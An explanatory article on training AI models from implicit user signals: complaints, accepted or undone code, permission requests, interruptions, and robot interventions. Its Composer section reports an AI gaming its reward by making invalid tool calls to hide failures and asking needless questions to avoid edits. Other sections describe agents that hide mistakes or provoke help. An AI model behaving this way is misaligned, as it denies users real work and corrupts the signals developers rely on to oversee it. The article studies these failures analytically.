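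Praise was a poor guide to quality. Many of the prompts that led to praise in the comparison chats were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users encouraged it when it complied. Complaints had less of this problem. Refusals made up under 3% of answers and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so most complaints were about unsatisfactory answers rather than refusals.

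Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could help produce better training examples. A stronger model answered each request twice, once from scratch and once after reading the original answer and the complaint. A reward model given the complaint rated the two answers about equally. Without the complaint, it preferred the answer written from scratch 81% of the time. Training on answers that took complaints into account improved results on a test of short questions but not on one of longer, more complex tasks.

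In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the automated judges are mainly at fault. They planted errors in good answers, for example by deleting the condition that stops a database command from erasing every user, and then asked models to improve the answers with and without a simulated complaint. They ran a similar test on 1,000 real complaints.

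| Problems fixed | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then selected the cases in which only the answer written with the complaint fixed the problem. They asked a strong language model which answer was better, and it should have chosen that answer every time. For real complaints, it did so in 34% of cases with the larger model's answers and 54% with the smaller model's. A developer who relied on such a judge would conclude that complaints were useless.

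The results for planted errors are more convincing than those for real complaints, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. People who checked the "fixed" verdicts on planted errors largely agreed with them (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). For real complaints, the kappa was only 0.24. The model that judged whether a problem was fixed could also read the complaint, so it may have rewarded answers for doing what the user asked, even when the user was wrong.

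A complaint can also show which part of an answer was at fault. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence about water being wet, and objects. The method has the model read the objection and then reconsider the probability of each word in its original answer. For each word, the training signal is

log(probability after reading the complaint) − log(probability before)

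Suppose the word "water" had a 40% chance of coming next before the complaint is taken into account and a 1% chance after. The signal is log(0.01/0.40), or about −3.7, so training makes the word much less likely in that position. The opening "yes" was acceptable, so the complaint barely changes its probability, and training barely changes how likely the model is to write it. A thumbs down would have counted against the whole sentence, including the "yes".

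Many complaints should not change the assistant's answers for other people, however clearly the user expresses them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each real complaint would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it classified only 47.9% as doing so. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications. In the paper's example, someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Training on that complaint would push the assistant towards vegan pasta for everybody. An assistant with memory could apply the preference to that user alone, though OpenAI found that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

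## Agents: rejections, interruptions and undone work as reward

A coding agent writes and changes programs for its user, who can decline its suggestions, refuse it permission to run a command, interrupt it or undo its work. Because the user wanted something specific, these acts are often easier to interpret than a skipped song. But an agent can avoid rejection by asking a question or doing nothing, whereas a feed always has to show something.

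### Suggestions that people decline

Cursor is a code editor that suggests edits as a programmer types, and the programmer presses Tab to accept one. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company behind Cursor trains its suggestion model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day.

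The training method is reinforcement learning, which gives a model a reward for each action and makes well-rewarded actions more likely. In the report's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If a model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, the expected reward of a suggestion is positive only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model should show a suggestion with a 40% chance, which has an expected reward of 0.15, but show nothing when the chance is 10% and the expected reward is −0.15. For any other threshold t, a designer can set the reward to 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection.

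Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. Size matters because the simple version of the reward is the same for a closing bracket as for a whole function, so a model could score well by suggesting only the obvious.

Another way to avoid unwanted suggestions is to filter them. According to a 2022 analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite, GitHub Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead changed the model that writes the suggestions. Its training method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, so the company keeps releasing new ones. Each round of release and data collection takes one and a half to two hours.

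The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer. For example, if users had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, they would have accepted 300 of every 1,000 and rejected 700. The new model would have made 790 suggestions in the same period, of which users would have accepted about 303 and rejected about 487.

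The report doesn't explain how Cursor compared the two models or show whether people kept the code they accepted. GitHub's *The road to better completions* does report retention for a new Copilot model, which had 20% more "accepted and retained characters" and a 12% higher acceptance rate.

A rejection is also harder to define than an acceptance. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source reconstruction of Cursor's method, records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit. The training data therefore counts a long suggestion as rejected even if the programmer is still reading it when the ten seconds run out.

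Acceptance depends on the developer as well as the code. A study described by Cursor found that junior developers are more likely to accept Tab suggestions, while senior developers are more likely to accept code from agents. The acceptance rate could therefore change if the mix of users changed, even if the suggestions stayed the same.

### Avoiding rejection without doing better work

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on a set of tests and can release a new version about every five hours. Learning from real users is attractive because they are much harder to simulate than their computers.

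Cursor's Composer model learned two ways to avoid a negative reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the instructions a model sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept the failure out of the data. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

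Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept favouring questions, and the share of responses that included edits fell steeply. The engineers noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. They have not published the new formula.

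Penalizing undone work can teach an agent to ask unnecessary questions. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, while a question earns 0. If the model has a 40% chance of making an edit the user keeps, the expected reward for editing is −0.2, so asking a question earns more even when the request is clear. Subtracting 0.3 for every question would make editing the better choice, but it would also discourage questions that the user needed to answer. The designer therefore needs a way to distinguish necessary questions from unnecessary ones.

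A reward of 0 for doing nothing was useful in the suggestion model because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. If Composer does nothing, the person who gave it a task is still waiting for the work to be done.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulated test, because people trying to get work done will notice it. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. But in both cases the reward did not capture this, and according to the account, engineers discovered the needless questions through monitoring. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to sycophancy in ChatGPT for a similar reason.

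In a live experiment with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. A model that attempted only easy edits could also improve the first two measures. The published comparison doesn't report how often each version edited code or give margins of error.

### Work that people keep or undo

An agent's work can look fine at first and fail later, so Cursor also checks what happens to it over time. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's code changes that remain after fixed intervals. Cursor uses it to compare versions of the software around its models. It also uses a language model to look for signs of satisfaction in users' replies. Cursor treats pasting in an error report as a reliable sign of failure, and moving on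 to the next feature as a strong sign of success. Moving on is the less reliable sign, because some people do so after deciding to fix the code themselves.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the code written by several agents was kept. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Only 59.4% of the code the agents produced ended up in a commit, a saved set of changes to a project. Most of the rest was code that the developer decided not to commit.

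More of the agents' output survived when people delegated more. In sessions where an agent wrote over 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% when a person and an agent wrote the code together. The researchers note that the agents' output may have been better in the first group, or people may have checked it less.

The security results give some reason to suspect that people checked code less when agents wrote almost all of it. An automated scanner found that these commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for commits written jointly by people and agents. The two groups may have worked on different kinds of project, so delegation may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a reward based on retention would have scored the less secure code higher.

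How researchers count undone work can also decide the result. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects and ran 88 analyses of how soon someone changed them. When they counted every line as independent evidence, code by Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, it did so in only 3, no more than after they shuffled the labels. Code by agents that work under closer supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and the method affected the size of this difference but almost never its direction.

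A reward based on counting deleted lines would have the same problem. If a company drops a feature and a programmer deletes the 500 lines that implemented it, the system records 500 rejections for a single decision that may have had nothing to do with the quality of the code.

### Permissions and interruptions

Many agents ask for permission before they act. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most permission requests are for routine commands, but Anthropic also suspects that many people approve them out of habit.

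Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission requests by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid participants refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Participants may have been less careful in the test environment than they would be with their own files. Anthropic also used the results to argue for replacing manual approval with an automatic check.

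With refusal rates like these, an approval is almost no evidence that a command was safe. Suppose that 1% of commands are dangerous and that users refuse 13.6% of those and 3% of the rest. An approval lowers the probability that a command was dangerous from 1% to just 0.9%. A refusal raises it to 4.4%, so most refused commands would still be harmless.

People can also let an agent act without asking and interrupt it if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience.

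| User's experience | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 sessions | Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% |
| About 750 sessions | Sessions with every action approved automatically | Over 40% |
| About 10 sessions | Turns the user interrupted | 5% |
| More experienced users | Turns the user interrupted | About 9% |

Experienced users seem to trust the agent more, yet they interrupt it more often. Anthropic's explanation is that they supervise it differently. New users check each action in advance and can refuse a bad one, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when necessary. On this explanation, more frequent interruptions don't necessarily mean that users like the agent's work less.

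For example, a new user and an experienced user might each object to something in 10% of turns. The new user raises half of these objections by refusing permission and the other half by interrupting, so they interrupt in 5% of turns. The experienced user approves everything automatically and can object only by interrupting, so they interrupt in 10% of turns, twice as often as the new user.

The reasons for interrupting partly support this explanation. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% came from people who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. But 7% came from people who had already received enough help, 7% from people who wanted to take the next step themselves and 5% from people who had changed their requirements. These last three reasons, 19% of the total, don't imply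 that the agent did anything wrong.

Anthropic acknowledges other possible explanations for the trend. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and the default settings push new users towards approving each action. The study's data also can't show how attentively any one person was watching. However, growing dissatisfaction is an unlikely explanation for experienced users' higher interruption rate, because people who have used a product for hundreds of sessions presumably find it useful.

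Frequent correction can also be an ordinary part of successful work. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted agents in 4.5% of turns and otherwise objected to or corrected the result in 45.7%. Yet a language model rated the success of 87.5% of sessions at 50 or higher out of 100. That is a lenient threshold, but so many sessions would be unlikely to meet it if every correction meant that the task had failed.

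A developer who penalised every interruption would treat inattentive users as satisfied. An agent trained this way could improve its score by making mistakes that are harder to notice. Fewer interruptions can still be a good sign when separate evidence shows success. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, according to Claude's classification.

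### Robots and the people who step in

Robotics researchers have built training methods around interruptions. Usually a person watches a robot and takes control when it makes a mistake, and the robot learns to copy the correction. This works badly if the person is a poor operator. Copying can also teach the wrong behavior. For example, if a safety driver brakes just before a collision, the car can learn to brake late instead of avoiding the danger.

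Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, proposed learning from the decision to intervene. Their method gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step. Reinforcement learning takes later rewards into account, so the robot can also learn to avoid situations that tend to lead to an intervention. Because 0 is better than −1, the absence of an intervention acts as weak approval.

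The person doesn't have to know the best action, only notice mistakes, which is often easier than correcting them. But the timing of interventions has to be informative. In most of the simulations, an artificial supervisor usually intervened when its own action would have been better than the robot's by more than a set margin, and rarely did otherwise. The table gives results for a simulated hand turning a pen, on a scale where the best reference controller scores 100.

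| Supervisor's own score | RLIF, informative timing | RLIF, random timing | Copying the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| About 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

With informative timing, the robot learned to do much better than a weak supervisor, but most of that advantage disappeared when the timing was random. Luo and colleagues also had a human operator supervise a real robot arm, which learned to insert a peg with a 100% success rate after six rounds of training (about 20 minutes in all) and to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate after seven rounds.

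Later work casts doubt on the assumption about timing. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's latest action was about as good just before an intervention as at other times, but its recent progress had usually stalled or reversed. It is therefore often a mistake to blame the last action, much like blaming one video when someone closes an app.

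In a further experiment, four people supervised simulated robots, and RLIF failed to learn either of two tasks in the time allowed, so good results with an artificial supervisor may not carry over to people. This doesn't contradict RLIF's earlier success with the peg and the cloth, because the tasks and the amount of training were different.

The researchers' own method, Q-OIL, gives a bonus to the person's corrective actions, treating them as hints about what to try. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pass some of this bonus back to the actions that led to the intervention, so the robot could learn to provoke people into helping. A feed that counts an angry reply as interest has a similar problem. Q-OIL avoids it by keeping a separate estimate of future reward that leaves out the bonus. Without the separate estimate, performance fell as the bonus grew.

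Q-OIL learned faster than the other methods with the four human supervisors, and its success rates were 10% to 50% higher in tests on a real robot arm. But only one person supervised the arm, and the study of timing had only eight participants.

People also step in late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, observed supervisors who failed to react in time or waited to see whether the robot would recover. The longer the delay, the harder it is to tell which action caused the intervention, and the weaker the evidence that not stepping in means approval.

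In this method, supervisors report afterwards roughly how much error they were tolerating. If a strict supervisor steps in when the total error passes 5 and a lenient one when it passes 10, a stretch that the lenient supervisor stopped was worse than one the strict supervisor allowed. But if the strict supervisor stopped one stretch and the lenient supervisor allowed another, either could be worse. The method learns only from comparisons of the first kind, using the formula that reward models apply to pairs of answers. In simulations it reduced crashes, though it depends on supervisors judging their own delays reasonably well.

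A robot may not be able to learn its task from interventions, even if they are perfectly timed. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stops it only when it descends too fast near the ground. A lander trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, so it avoided every intervention but never landed. Composer asked needless questions for a similar reason, since the model could avoid bad edits by not editing.

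If a supervisor steps in whenever the robot departs from the ideal action, only ideal behaviour avoids intervention. If the supervisor objects to just one dangerous action, a great many behaviours avoid it, and most of them may be useless. Pronovost and colleagues therefore add a reason to stay close to what the robot could already do. At each step, their method, RIFT, gives a reward of

−φ − ω·D

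where φ is the chance of an intervention, D measures how far the robot's behaviour has moved from its original behaviour, and ω sets how much that matters. The researchers prove that, at the optimum, the robot causes no more interventions than it did originally. The lander trained this way learned to land, and RIFT did better than RLIF across a range of simulated tasks, especially when interventions revealed little about the task.

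All the supervisors in these tests were programs. RIFT also works only if the original behaviour contains some knowledge of the task beyond how to avoid interventions. It barely changed the success rate of a robot that had learned only from interventions and succeeded nearly half the time.
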